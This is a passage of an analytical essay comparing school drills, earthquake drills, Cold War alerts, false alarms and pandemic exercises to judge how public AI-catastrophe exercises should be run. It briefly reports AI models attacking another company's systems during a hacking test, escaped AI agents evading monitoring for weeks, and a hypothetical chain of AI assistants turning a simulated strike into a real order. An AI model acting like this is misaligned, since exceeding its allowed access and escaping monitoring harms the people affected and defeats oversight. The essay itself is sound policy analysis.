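Evidence on the effects of realism is limited, although people feel strongly about it. In the national survey, 29 percent of teachers knew of students who had suffered trauma or heightened anxiety after a drill, and teachers whose drills had more realistic features were more likely to report this. However, only 6 percent of teachers reported recorded gunfire and 1 percent reported fake blood. The most common realistic feature was the presence of police. In a separate survey of about 300 teachers, those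 whose drills had more components did not report more traumatic stress.

Debriefing can't explain much of the disagreement, because few schools seem to do it thoroughly. Only one in ten teachers said their school offered mental health support after drills. The National Academies list the effects of individual parts of a drill among the main gaps in the research, so researchers don't know how much debriefing helps.

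The National Academies nevertheless recommend one, and advise states to ban deception and intense simulations. Where a state doesn't act, they want local school districts to impose the ban and make schools announce every drill beforehand. They base some of this on professional consensus because the experiments don't exist. The advice is still sensible, since a fake gunman could plausibly harm participants and has no demonstrated benefit over practising the same steps calmly. The Maryland Center for School Safety reached a similar view after a statewide study. It affirmed the value of drills for preparedness but called for more consistency and more attention to emotional safety.

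Averages can also hide harm to a minority. *Drills or Distress?* (Temple, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) drew on a study that had followed 2,033 students since 2018. Girls, students with a disability, and those with probable anxiety or suicidal thoughts were more likely to feel anxious after an active shooter drill. The paper did not show that drills caused these students' wider problems, but it suggests that a drill can make a few students miserable even when most of the class finds it dull. Other people may not notice this distress. At the emergency department, parents and other caregivers consistently underestimated how anxious and depressed the young people felt after drills.

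Adults who volunteer for an AI exercise should be at less risk than children, who have to attend school and often have to take part in its drills. Adults can leave if they are upset. But those who sign up to rehearse an AI catastrophe may include many who are already frightened of one.

### Drop, cover and hold on

The Great ShakeOut has few of these problems. The organisers announce the date and time in advance, and the drill takes about a minute. Participants drop to the floor, get under something sturdy and hold on. Hobbs (2019) reported in *Over 66 million people participate in international ShakeOut* that more than 10 million of that year's registered participants were in California. Registration tends to overstate participation, because a school or government office can sign up everyone in the building.

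The first ShakeOut grew out of a scientific scenario. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey led a study, with more than 300 partners, of what a magnitude 7.8 earthquake on the San Andreas fault would do to southern California. *Great ShakeOut Earthquake Drills* (Benthien and Wood, 2016) describes how the state used the scenario for a large emergency management exercise, and how the ShakeOut's organisers built a drill for households, schools and businesses around the same earthquake. This is a useful precedent for AI because officials can work through the difficult parts of a scenario in one exercise while the public practises one simple action from it in another.

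Benthien and Wood say the drills are meant to get people to prepare before an earthquake and to make them more likely to protect themselves during one. There is some evidence about the first aim. In April 2009, about five months after the original drill, researchers surveyed 2,052 people who had registered for it. They asked whether people had practised a disaster plan, helped others prepare, gone to preparedness meetings, played an online earthquake game or joined the ShakeOut's MySpace group. The answers fell into four patterns. One group had done very little. Everyone in another group had done the drill but nothing else on the list, so for these people the drill did not lead to the campaign's other activities.

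The survey can't show how much of the other groups' activity was due to the ShakeOut. People who register for an earthquake drill probably care about earthquakes already, and the researchers had no earlier answers from them and no comparison group. The survey also relied on respondents' accounts of their own behaviour. As for the second purpose, counts of participants can't show whether people who practised in November will drop to the floor when a real earthquake shakes the room the following March.

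The ShakeOut is good evidence that a public rehearsal of a frightening disaster can become routine. It has run every year since 2008 without relying on fear, probably because the drill is short and simple, and Californians have long accepted that earthquakes will happen.

### Operation Alert

From 1954 to 1961, the US government held a yearly exercise called Operation Alert to rehearse for a nuclear attack. Sirens sounded in cities that planners regarded as likely targets, and people in the streets were supposed to take cover until the all-clear. Federal officials practised leaving Washington.

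In New York, refusing to take cover during the drill was a crime. On 15 June 1955, a group of pacifists stayed in City Hall Park when the sirens went off, and the police arrested them. One was Dorothy Day, a journalist who had co-founded the Catholic Worker Movement. She and others came back in later years, and some went to jail. In 1960, several hundred people gathered to refuse, including young mothers with their children, and the police arrested only a few. The protest grew again in 1961, the drill's last year.

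The protesters objected that the drills made nuclear war seem survivable, and therefore easier to accept. They had a strong case that taking cover in a subway station would do little for someone close to a hydrogen bomb, though shelter could have saved people further away by protecting them from fallout. Their claim about public opinion is harder to judge. Someone who took cover for a few minutes each year may have concluded that the government was prepared, or that the whole idea was absurd, and the number of arrests doesn't show which was more common. Most New Yorkers went along with the drills for years. Missiles, which were shortening the warning time, and the Kennedy administration's turn to fallout shelters also helped end the drills.

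Nobody makes this objection to the ShakeOut, because preparing for an earthquake can't make one more likely. Governments decide whether to fight a nuclear war, so holding a drill for one also implies a view about policy, whatever the host intends. AI catastrophes are closer to nuclear war in this respect, because companies choose which systems to build and governments choose what to allow. Opponents could reasonably complain that an exercise treats loss of control as a natural hazard and gets the public used to a risk that somebody could have declined to take.

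### Five features compared

The drills differ in whether they teach an action that works, whether people know about them beforehand, how realistic they are, how often people repeat them, and whether people trust the host.

| Feature | School drills | ShakeOut | Operation Alert | Public AI exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action that works | Clear steps, with little evidence on lives saved | A simple action that experts recommend | Shelter, of little use near a blast | Available for some outages and scams, not for loss of control itself |
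| Advance notice | Varies by school | Date and time published | Yes | The host can give it |
| Realism | Usually low, occasionally extreme | Low | Sirens and cleared streets | The host can keep it low |
| Repetition | Often several times a year | Yearly | Yearly | Possible, but the advice may change |
| Trust in the host | Mixed | People or their organisations sign up | Low among protesters, who faced arrest | Uncertain, especially if AI companies help |

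Three cases can't show which of the five features matters most, particularly as they also differ in many other ways. The table does show that a host can't count on advance notice and annual repetition to prevent organised resistance, since Operation Alert had both and still produced it.

Organizers could easily announce an AI exercise in advance and keep its realism low, since a discussion needs no sirens, actors or sudden messages on people's phones. Advance notice and low realism seem to matter most for anxiety in schools.

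Drills for AI incidents would be harder to repeat, because the advice may go out of date sooner. The classrooms in New York improved because the four steps stayed the same for years, and a Californian who learned to drop, cover and hold on in 2008 can do the same today. A household taught to recognise a cloned voice by its flat tone, however, would be worse off once the clones improved. It would do better to practise ending the call and ringing back on a number it already has, which doesn't depend on how good the technology is. Repeating a drill can also distress participants if the action isn't useful, because they get little more than a yearly reminder of the danger. Teachers whose schools held several drills a year were more likely to know of distressed students than those whose schools held only one, although schools in more dangerous areas may simply hold more drills.

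The most serious gap is that people have no action to practise that would help against the AI system itself. An exercise about a payments failure could give them something to practise, as the ShakeOut does, but one about loss of control would leave them watching or have them go through motions they may suspect are pointless, as the protesters in City Hall Park did.

A host has only partial control over trust. It can make participation voluntary, since compulsory drills in New York turned refusing to take cover into an act of protest. But it can't quickly change what people think of the government or of AI companies, and an exercise about AI would be hard to run credibly without the companies' technical help. The ShakeOut didn't have this problem because its partners weren't creating the hazard they were preparing people for.

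People also seem to distinguish between rehearsals for professionals and rehearsals that involve everyone. In *Perceived effectiveness and intrusiveness of school security countermeasures*, a survey of American parents, recent students and school staff, more than 80 percent of each group considered emergency drills for staff effective and were comfortable with them. For drills that included students, the figure was 84 percent among parents but only 36 percent among recent students and 21 percent among staff, the two groups most likely to have been through such drills. The public might likewise be happy for engineers and officials to rehearse AI incidents but much less keen to take part themselves.

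## How exercises are mistaken for real events or read as plots

Even a calm, voluntary and well-announced exercise can do harm if people misunderstand it. They may think the emergency is real, decide after a later disaster that the hosts knew it was coming, or suspect from the start that it is cover for something else. The best-documented cases involve missiles, an invasion, a virus and soldiers in Texas rather than AI.

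### Test data on the live screens

At about three in the morning on 9 November 1979, William Odom, a military aide at the White House, phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Odom told him that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles at the United States, then called back to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to phone the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski, and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reprints it with declassified documents about the night.

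NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, had been testing its computers with software that simulated one. The simulated attack somehow appeared on the regular warning displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

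The separation between test and live computers failed, and nothing on the display marked the attack as a simulation. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote in an explanation for Carter attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. But another safeguard worked. Some satellites and radars sent their data straight to the other command posts, where officials noticed within a minute that the sensors weren't detecting any missiles. They ruled out an attack in less than six minutes.

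Brown assured Carter that this could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. The promise was bold, because NORAD could not reproduce the failure, as its commander later acknowledged. NORAD later built a separate test site away from the mountain that housed the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

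Another test caused a false alert seven months later, on 3 June 1980, when a faulty chip made command post screens show missiles that didn't exist. To look for the fault, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration and reproduced the error on 6 June, so bomber crews started their engines for the second time that week. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain that NORAD checked its communication lines by constantly sending a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Afterwards, NORAD switched to a line check that didn't mention missiles.

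Officials talking in a meeting room can't set off a warning system, but AI tools could carry an exercise into real operations. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, an opinion piece about military exercises in autumn 2026, describes how this might happen. One AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes an urgent response. If the exercise label disappears along the way, an officer sees three reports that seem to confirm one another but all come from the same invented event. The article gives no actual case. The closest is the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's models attacked another company's systems while taking a hacking test.

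### The Hawaii missile alert

At 8:07 am on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way, that people should take shelter immediately, and that this was not a drill. The warning came from a drill in which the state's emergency management agency was testing three warning officers with a recording that imitated a call from the US military's Pacific Command. The recording included the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included "this is not a drill" because whoever wrote the script had copied the text of a real alert, according to staff of the FCC, the US communications regulator.

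One officer later said that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". He chose the template for a live alert and clicked "yes" when asked to confirm (South Carolina Public Radio, 2018). The confirmation step might stop someone who had picked the wrong template by accident, but it was useless here because the officer believed the attack was real and meant to send the warning.

No rule required a second person to approve an alert. Such a rule would probably have prevented the false missile alert, since the other officers knew they were in a drill. The night and day supervisors had also misunderstood each other, so the drill went ahead without enough supervision, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

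The agency was also unprepared to correct the mistake. It took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alert was false and 38 minutes to send a correction to phones and broadcasters, according to a summary of the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. Its exercise plan had no procedure for an all-clear, and its checklist for missile alerts didn't include telling the press officer. The agency changed its rules to require two people to sign off on tests and live alerts, according to *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* by FCC official Fowlkes (2018). The FCC also advised emergency workers everywhere to stop saying "this is not a drill" during drills, according to KALW's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018).

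Two psychologists, Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver, used Twitter to study how long fear lasted after Hawaii's false missile alert. They collected 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people who probably lived there, according to the University of California, Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert*. *Hawaiian tweeters displayed heightened anxiety for days after false missile alert* (Warren, 2019) reports that about 3 percent of each day's tweets contained a word such as "afraid" or "worried" in the weeks before the alert, compared with about 8 percent on the day itself. Anxious tweets kept increasing until the official correction, and their share took two days to settle (Warren, 2019).

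People who had used no anxious words before the alert took 41 hours to settle, and even then used more than before. People who had used some took 23 hours. The small group who had used the most anxious words used fewer afterwards, and Jones and Silver suggest that the scare may have given them a sense of perspective. Chance would produce some of this pattern even without an alert, because people chosen for having used no anxious words can't use fewer, while those chosen for using unusually many will tend to use fewer later. This effect doesn't explain the jump on the day of the alert, which is the more important result.

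Twitter users aren't typical of the population, and someone who tweets the word "afraid" isn't necessarily frightened. Still, two days roughly matches the result of the small follow-up of viewers of *The Day After*.

The alert may have done more lasting damage to trust. In *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019) sorted by theme 14,530 tweets from the 76 minutes after the alert. After the correction, people complained that they hadn't known how to shelter from a missile, and asked how they could trust the next warning. Murthy and colleagues didn't report how common each complaint was, or whether anyone went on to ignore a real alert. Fowlkes told Congress that the mistake had caused "widespread panic" and damaged the credibility of alerts. The tweets support her claim about credibility, at least for some people. They are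 also evidence of fear, but not that people fled in ways that made things worse.

### An invasion on the evening news

Imedi, a pro-government television channel in Georgia, deliberately showed the public a simulation, which nobody had intended in the NORAD and Hawaii cases. On the evening of 13 March 2010, it ran about half an hour of invented news in which Russian forces invaded the country and President Mikheil Saakashvili died. The broadcast used footage from the war Russia and Georgia had fought 19 months earlier.

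An introduction described the programme as a simulation of what might happen, but no label stayed on screen. Anyone who switched on a few minutes late saw what looked like an ordinary news bulletin about an invasion. Mobile phone networks jammed and emergency calls surged. Some Georgians reportedly ran into the streets or collapsed. These are press reports rather than measurements, so they can't show how many people believed the broadcast or for how long.

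The label identifying Imedi's programme as fiction failed as a safeguard because viewers could easily miss it. Unlike the broadcasters of *The Day After*, Imedi did little to make the fiction clear, and it chose a disaster that many viewers already expected.

Imedi's broadcast also looked like propaganda. In the fictional bulletin, opposition leaders cooperated with the invaders. The channel's head had served in President Saakashvili's government, and Saakashvili said afterwards that the scenario was close to what could really happen. The opposition accused the government of using the broadcast to smear it. Labelling the bulletin more clearly as fiction would have prevented the fright, but the opposition would still have objected to how it was portrayed.

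### Event 201 and the claim of foreknowledge

The hosts of Event 201 clearly labelled it an exercise, and there seems to have been little confusion about that on the day. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held it in New York on 18 October 2019. People from business, government and public health discussed how to coordinate their response to a new coronavirus. In the scenario, the virus passed from bats to pigs to people, starting in Brazil, and killed 65 million people. The designers based it largely on SARS but made it spread more easily among people with mild symptoms, according to Science Feedback's *Event 201 isn't evidence that authorities knew or planned the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022).

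Few people paid attention to Event 201 at the time. Full Fact's *Event 201 didn't predict the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020) found that the Telegraph seems to have been the only major news outlet in Britain to cover it. After a real coronavirus spread from Wuhan, the conspiracy website InfoWars ran a headline on 24 January 2020 saying that the Gates Foundation and others had "predicted" up to 65 million deaths in a simulation three months before. FactCheck.org's *New Coronavirus Wasn't 'Predicted' In Simulation* also rebutted the article's claim that the foundation had funded a group with a patent on the virus. The patent was for a weakened coronavirus meant as a vaccine for chickens.

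The organisers replied the same day. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) explains that they had modelled a fictional pandemic, had explicitly said it was not a prediction, and had used inputs that didn't resemble the new virus. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. still later told the comedian Theo Von that Event 201 showed officials already knew about COVID-19. Kennedy became US health secretary in 2025, which put him in charge of the department that had held Crimson Contagion.

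The effect of these claims on people's beliefs or behaviour is much harder to establish. Erokhin, Yosipof and Komendantova (2022), in *COVID-19 Conspiracy Theories Discussion on Twitter*, counted 138,061 tweets on the theory that Bill Gates had a part in the pandemic, and found that the discussion lasted throughout their study period, which ended in November 2021. But they counted any English tweet that mentioned both the virus and "Bill Gates", including tweets that mocked the theory. They also list several possible sources for the theory besides pandemic simulations, including a 2015 talk in which Gates warned of an outbreak, so his accusers would have had plenty to cite even without Event 201.

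Some conspiracy beliefs were associated with different behaviour. Imhoff and Lamberty (2020), in *A Bioweapon or a Hoax?*, surveyed about 800 people in the United States and Britain in March 2020. Those who thought the pandemic was a hoax were less likely to report washing their hands or keeping their distance. Those who thought someone had made the virus on purpose were more likely to report buying weapons or withdrawing cash. The second belief is closer to the story told about Event 201, but the survey's conspiracy questions covered the virus and its makers, not the exercise, and its results can't show that the beliefs caused the behaviour. Although the claims about Event 201 are well documented, their effect is unknown.

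The timing looks suspicious mainly to someone who doesn't know how common these exercises are. If organisations held four large pandemic exercises a year at random times, the chance that at least one would fall in the three months before a real pandemic would be about 63 percent. Even with one exercise a year, it would be 22 percent. Anyone looking for foreknowledge in 2019 also had more than one exercise to choose from. Crimson Contagion had ended two months before Event 201, and the virus in its scenario came from China, although it was influenza.

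AI exercises are already common enough that a real incident is likely to resemble one. RAND's four AI crisis scenarios have been used in 27 sessions. Their designers also try to choose plausible events, so if AI agents ever attack a power grid, someone will probably find an exercise that resembles the attack.

### Jade Helm 15

In spring 2015, some Texans decided that a coming military exercise was a plot, although no disaster had prompted the suspicion. The exercise, Jade Helm 15, trained about 1,200 American special operations troops across several southern and western states from July to September. Planning slides had appeared online with a map that marked Texas and Utah as "hostile", meaning that they would represent enemy territory in the exercise. Rumours spread that the army was about to impose martial law, take people's guns and use closed Walmart stores as detention centres.

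The army sent an officer to a public meeting in Bastrop, Texas, to answer questions from a large and often disbelieving audience. The next day, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the Texas State Guard to monitor the exercise. He may have meant to reassure people, but ordering the Guard to watch the army also implied that the army might need watching. In a national poll that May, about a third of Republican primary voters agreed that the government was trying to take over Texas. Some were probably expressing dislike of President Obama rather than a firm belief. But a few people were serious, and in August the authorities arrested three men in North Carolina and accused them of stockpiling weapons and making explosives to resist martial law.

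The exercise ended without incident. In 2018, Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said that Russian propaganda had helped inflate the scare, though some people were clearly already willing to believe it.

Jade Helm shows that advance notice doesn't always prevent suspicion. People had months of notice and could question an officer in person, but the rumours still grew. The military didn't let journalists watch the training, and it is unclear whether doing so would have helped. The most avoidable mistake was labelling places "hostile" on the map. The planners knew that they were assigning roles in a game, but the label read like an accusation to people who lived there.

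An AI exercise could easily produce a document like that. The briefing for CSIS's game with members of Congress had an AI agent playing Beijing. A scenario about an influence campaign might portray opponents of data centres as unwittingly helping it, and real opponents would have good reason to object.

### Fearmongering, marketing or lobbying

Critics already accuse people who warn about AI of spreading fear for its own sake, advertising how powerful their products are, or seeking rules that only big companies can afford. An exercise about an AI catastrophe would face all these accusations.

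In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argue against spreading fear. They define a technopanic as an intense reaction to a new technology among the public, politicians and academics. They accept that AI can do real harm and that many critics of AI discuss it calmly, but they object to people who use terror to win support for extreme measures. They argue that news outlets compete for the most outlandish headline, that extinction gets most of the attention while other risks get too little, and that frightened politicians may pass rules that block useful inventions. One of their examples is a 2023 essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to stop large AI training runs.

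The argument is even stronger when applied to an exercise. The catastrophe has already happened in the scenario, so nobody at the table discusses how likely it is, as someone reading about it could. Nobody represents the people whom emergency rules would harm, such as a patient whose new drug is delayed. Such games are also biased toward action. An audience might therefore come away supporting a law that it would have rejected after a fuller debate, even if the host told no lies. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues list references to science fiction and calls for sweeping state control among the signs of a technopanic. A game called Robot Insurgency, in which players consider setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, would be easy to cite as an example.

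Defenders of such exercises reply that the claim that catastrophe crowds out other concerns is partly testable. When Hoes and Gilardi tested it, headlines about catastrophe left people as worried about present harms as before. Defenders also argue that critics who call the fear "panic" are assuming it is out of proportion. Whether it is depends on how large the danger is, and criticizing somebody's tone can't settle that. If the danger is serious, they add, rules that are too weak also do harm.

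The Hugging Face break-in has also made escaped agents harder to dismiss as science fiction, although it is not evidence that AI will kill everyone. Rehearsing a response to such an incident is not a call to stop AI research, and a government that knows how to contain one may feel less need for a ban. The players in Robot Insurgency asked about the economic effects of their emergency measures, and some asked about civil rights, so these discussions can consider the downsides of a response. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues are right that vivid disasters can distort a debate. That risk is a weak reason not to rehearse a response, though it is a reason to show the response's downsides alongside its benefits.

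The other two charges concern who is giving the warning. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people wondered why they kept building AI. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain, argued that year that large companies were promoting the fear to get regulation that would hurt their open-source competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of much the same thing.

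The suspicion is reasonable because the companies do have these interests, but it can't explain all the warnings. University researchers with no product to sell also signed the statement, and Alan Turing speculated in 1951 that machines might one day take control, long before anyone could profit from the idea. A company can also give a true warning for selfish reasons. The rules a company supports help test the accusation. Ng has a point if a company asks for a licence that only a rich firm could obtain, but the accusation is harder to sustain against one that backs limits on its own largest models.

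### What this means for an AI exercise

People are unlikely to mistake a tabletop exercise for a real emergency, because it looks like a meeting. The material made for it is more likely to mislead them. Hosts often make realistic news bulletins as injects, and someone could cut one from the livestream and post it without the exercise label. The result would resemble the Imedi broadcast on a smaller scale, and would be more convincing than the original if the host had used AI to generate the footage. An exercise that involved real alert systems, or AI agents with access to live networks, would carry the more serious risks seen at NORAD and in Hawaii.

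If a real incident follows an exercise, somebody will almost certainly claim that the organisers knew about it in advance. How many people believe the claim may depend on the host, and an AI company would be in a much worse position than the organisers of Event 201. The Johns Hopkins center had no coronavirus to release, so its accusers had to invent a connection, but an AI company builds the systems in its own scenario. If it rehearsed the escape of an AI agent in March and one of its agents escaped in June, people could fairly ask what it had changed in between. Greater Manchester Police had no good answer to a similar question. The company couldn't answer by saying that the scenario was not a prediction, because the complaint would be that it had seen the danger and carried on.

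Suspicion of the host's motives is the most likely of these problems, because it exists before anyone announces an exercise. Many readers thought even Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was marketing, and they would probably be no less suspicious of an exercise the company had paid for. A government host would not be accused of selling a product, but it could face rumours like those about Jade Helm, especially if its scenario involved emergency powers. A think tank would have to explain who funds it. An exercise run jointly by the government and AI companies would bring together the two groups that the public distrusted in RAND's Societal Warfare games.

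Foreign governments may be suspicious as well. After the NORAD false alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". During Able Archer, a NATO command exercise in 1983, Soviet forces made unusual preparations for war. According to Eurasia Review's article, a later US intelligence review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared that the exercise concealed a real attack, but that the depth of their fear was uncertain. In the opening turn of Robot Insurgency, players discussed how to respond if China had carried out an act of war. If officials held that discussion on a public livestream, the Chinese government could watch it.

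## What private rehearsal achieves and what it leaves out

Holding an exercise in private avoids many of these problems, unless someone leaks the scenario. The benefits the host gives up depend on the purpose of the exercise. Exercises can have at least seven benefits: testing plans and legal authority, building working relationships, finding technical weaknesses, engaging leaders, teaching the public protective actions, letting outsiders check that someone has fixed the gaps, and creating political support for preparation.

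### Which benefits need an audience

Testing a plan requires the people who would carry it out, and usually a lawyer. Spectators add little to the test unless the plan depends on what the public does. For example, if officials assume that most households will stay off the phone network for a day, people in those households can judge better than officials whether that is realistic.

Working relationships form among the people who take part, so who is invited matters more than whether the public watches. A company that wasn't at CISA's first AI exercise gained no contacts from it. Technical weaknesses are hard to find in any tabletop, because nobody touches the equipment. Engineers who test real systems for them need access and time, and an audience would mostly add a security risk.

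Leaders learn from having to decide. Cameras might persuade a minister to attend, but could make her less candid once she is there.

Teaching protective actions involves the public, but an agency can work out its advice in a closed session before publishing it. However, people who only read the advice get no practice, and the New York classrooms that rehearsed lockdowns kept improving for several drills after their first training.

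Outsiders can check that someone has closed a gap only if they know what it was and what happened to it afterwards. A livestream can show them an official getting stuck, but not whether anyone later solved the problem. A written list of gaps, with a person and a date beside each, would serve them better than watching the exercise.

Preparation needs some publicity to win political support, because legislators rarely fund solutions to problems they haven't heard of. A private briefing for a few committee members may be enough to get a small budget approved, but a programme that costs billions or burdens citizens probably needs wider support.

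Private exercises can provide four of the seven benefits. The other three require outsiders to learn something, though not necessarily by watching.

### The case for closed doors

The British government has argued that officials are more candid in exercises when the records stay private. In 2020, a member of the public asked for records of Exercise Cygnus, a national influenza exercise held four years earlier. The Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government, refused. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2021), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's freedom of information regulator, sets out the department's reasons. The Cabinet Office said agencies needed to test their plans without worrying that the public would later debate choices they had made in an exercise. It also said that if ministers expected publication, they would think too much about how a decision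 would look, and local emergency bodies would hold back from national exercises.

The commissioner agreed, at least about records made during play. Players under pressure have to consider extreme measures they would normally reject, and publication could make an idea from a game look like an organisation's policy. For example, a serving official who suggested electromagnetic pulse weapons in the Robot Insurgency exercise might spend years explaining the remark if RAND had attached her name to it.

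The person who requested the records replied that the players were among the most senior people in government, and so the least likely to be frightened into silence. He also pointed out that much about Cygnus was already public and that officials still seemed to be speaking frankly. The commissioner herself called the withheld material relatively mundane. Both sides were predicting how officials would behave, and no experiment appears to have compared the same exercise with and without an audience. Making an exercise public could plausibly make participants less candid, but how much less is unknown.

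Other information is secret for more concrete reasons. An intelligence officer can't describe a source on a livestream. An AI company might tell a regulator in private that its monitoring missed an agent for weeks, but would hesitate to say so in front of competitors, investors and people who might sue. AI companies do publish general warnings about the danger. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale lists existential risks to humanity among its major risk factors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. Details of a particular failure are more sensitive, but they are also much more useful in an exercise.

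Hosts also worry about giving attackers a list of weaknesses. This is a good reason to withhold an unpatched fault in a water plant's controls, but a weaker reason to hide that two agencies both think they are in charge. An attacker could exploit that confusion, but keeping it quiet also removes pressure to resolve it. Software researchers partly solve this problem by reporting a fault privately to the company responsible and publishing it after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not the company has repaired it. Some gaps in an AI response plan, such as a shortage of backup equipment for the grid, would take far longer to close.

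Publishing an after-action report is riskier for AI incidents than for pandemics, because criminals and foreign governments read such reports and an AI agent with internet access could too. The British government, by contrast, could not claim that publishing the Cygnus findings would make influenza more dangerous.

### Exercise Cygnus

More than 950 people took part in Cygnus from 18 to 20 October 2016. They came from the Department of Health and 12 other departments, the health services, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, eight local emergency planning groups and six prisons. As far as possible, they worked where they would have worked in a real pandemic and communicated by phone and email, which made the exercise more realistic than a tabletop. Ministers and officials held four simulated meetings of COBR, the committee that directs the government's response to a crisis.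 The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The government had ordered a vaccine, but it had not arrived.

According to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), written in 2017, Britain's command arrangements were sound but its plans and capacity were insufficient for a severe pandemic. There was no overview of the many plans. The 2011 national strategy referred to plans or organisations that no longer existed. Some organisations had no written plan and relied on their staff's fading memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

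Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could look after them. In the spring of 2020, English hospitals discharged thousands of patients into care homes, where many residents died of COVID-19, though how much the discharges contributed is disputed. Care providers said that year that nobody had involved them in fixing the problems Cygnus had exposed.

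The participants also knew little about how the public would react. They considered mass burials and "population triage", or rationing treatment when the health service can't meet demand. Public Health England found no evidence that the likely public reaction had influenced some of the key decisions, and called the players' assumptions about it "unsubstantiated". It suggested that this might be partly because the exercise lacked live rolling news coverage, and recommended research. Players in Robot Insurgency likewise guessed at the public's behaviour. Officials can at least learn from a closed exercise that they are guessing, and could then find out more through surveys or interviews, without needing an audience.

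#### What officials achieved in private

Cygnus led to useful work that did not need to be public. Participants listed the legal restrictions that would get in their way, and officials then drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill. A minister told Parliament on 20 October 2020 that the draft had allowed the government to produce emergency legislation quickly, according to Parallel Parliament (2020), a website that reproduces parliamentary debates. PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic* also traces the Coronavirus Bill of March 2020 to the exercise. This is good evidence that a private exercise can help prepare legal authority for a real emergency.

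The exercise also engaged leaders for a while. The health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, chaired one of the COBR meetings. He left the post in July 2018, so the health secretary who faced COVID-19 had not chaired that meeting.

#### Four years to publication

Outsiders could not check the rest. In *About Exercise Cygnus* (2020), the UK Government says that it accepted all 22 recommendations and that "actions on all 22" had gone forward in its plans. That does not mean the actions were finished, and until 2020 the public could not ask about the recommendations because it had not seen them. The same document says the government had not originally intended to publish the report.

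In March 2020, newspapers reported that the exercise had exposed shortages of protective equipment, intensive care beds and mortuary space. The Telegraph said the findings had been "too terrifying" to release, according to Dyer in *Pandemic preparedness*. Moosa Qureshi, an NHS doctor, requested the report and threatened to sue. The health department refused his request first on grounds of cost, then under the exemption for policy development, according to the campaign website Cygnus Reports. The Guardian published a leaked copy in May. The health department released the report on 20 October, after the information commissioner set a deadline and while Qureshi was appealing to the courts. The BMJ noted that the official version contained no more than the leaked one.

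The department had assured Qureshi that it held no further reports on the findings of Cygnus, but he then sought two documents about planning for surges in demand. Leigh Day's *Information Commissioner orders DHSC to disclose pandemic surge planning documents* (2021), written by his lawyers, says they resulted from lessons from the exercise and are relevant to any pandemic in which doctors must ration care. In June 2021, the commissioner ordered the department to release both, according to the ICO's *Department of Health and Social Care* (2021). A month later, however, she let the Cabinet Office withhold the minutes of the simulated COBR meetings and the reports that local groups had written during play. Players had produced the minutes under stress, and the published report already covered the issues in them. Officials had written the health department's documents later, with time to reflect.

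Her two rulings show that a government can protect frank discussion and still publish the results. People can ask whether care homes now have a plan without reading a transcript of what a minister blurted out on the second day.

Most of the report deals with missing plans, specialist advice and cooperation between agencies, which makes it hard to see why the findings would have terrified people. But it came out during a pandemic that was already killing people, so its reception isn't evidence of how readers would have reacted in 2017. Earlier publication might not have saved many lives, because Cygnus dealt with influenza and did not cover how to prevent widespread transmission, which turned out to be the most urgent problem in early 2020. It would still have given care providers, doctors and opposition politicians more than two years to ask about social care and protective equipment, although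 ministers might not have spent the money.

#### What the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended

*The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, ends its chapter on learning from experience with a part headed "A lack of action". It recommends that the UK's four governments hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years. Each exercise should cover all stages, from the first outbreak to several waves over a number of years, so it could not start in week seven and leave out the earlier weeks. It should also consider how to help vulnerable people.

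The inquiry also wanted each government to publish a report on every civil emergency exercise within three months, followed by an action plan that names the steps to take and the body responsible for each, as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* sets out. The action plan would be due within six months, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. A single online archive would hold the reports and plans from across the country, though the inquiry specified access for people who work on emergencies rather than for everyone.

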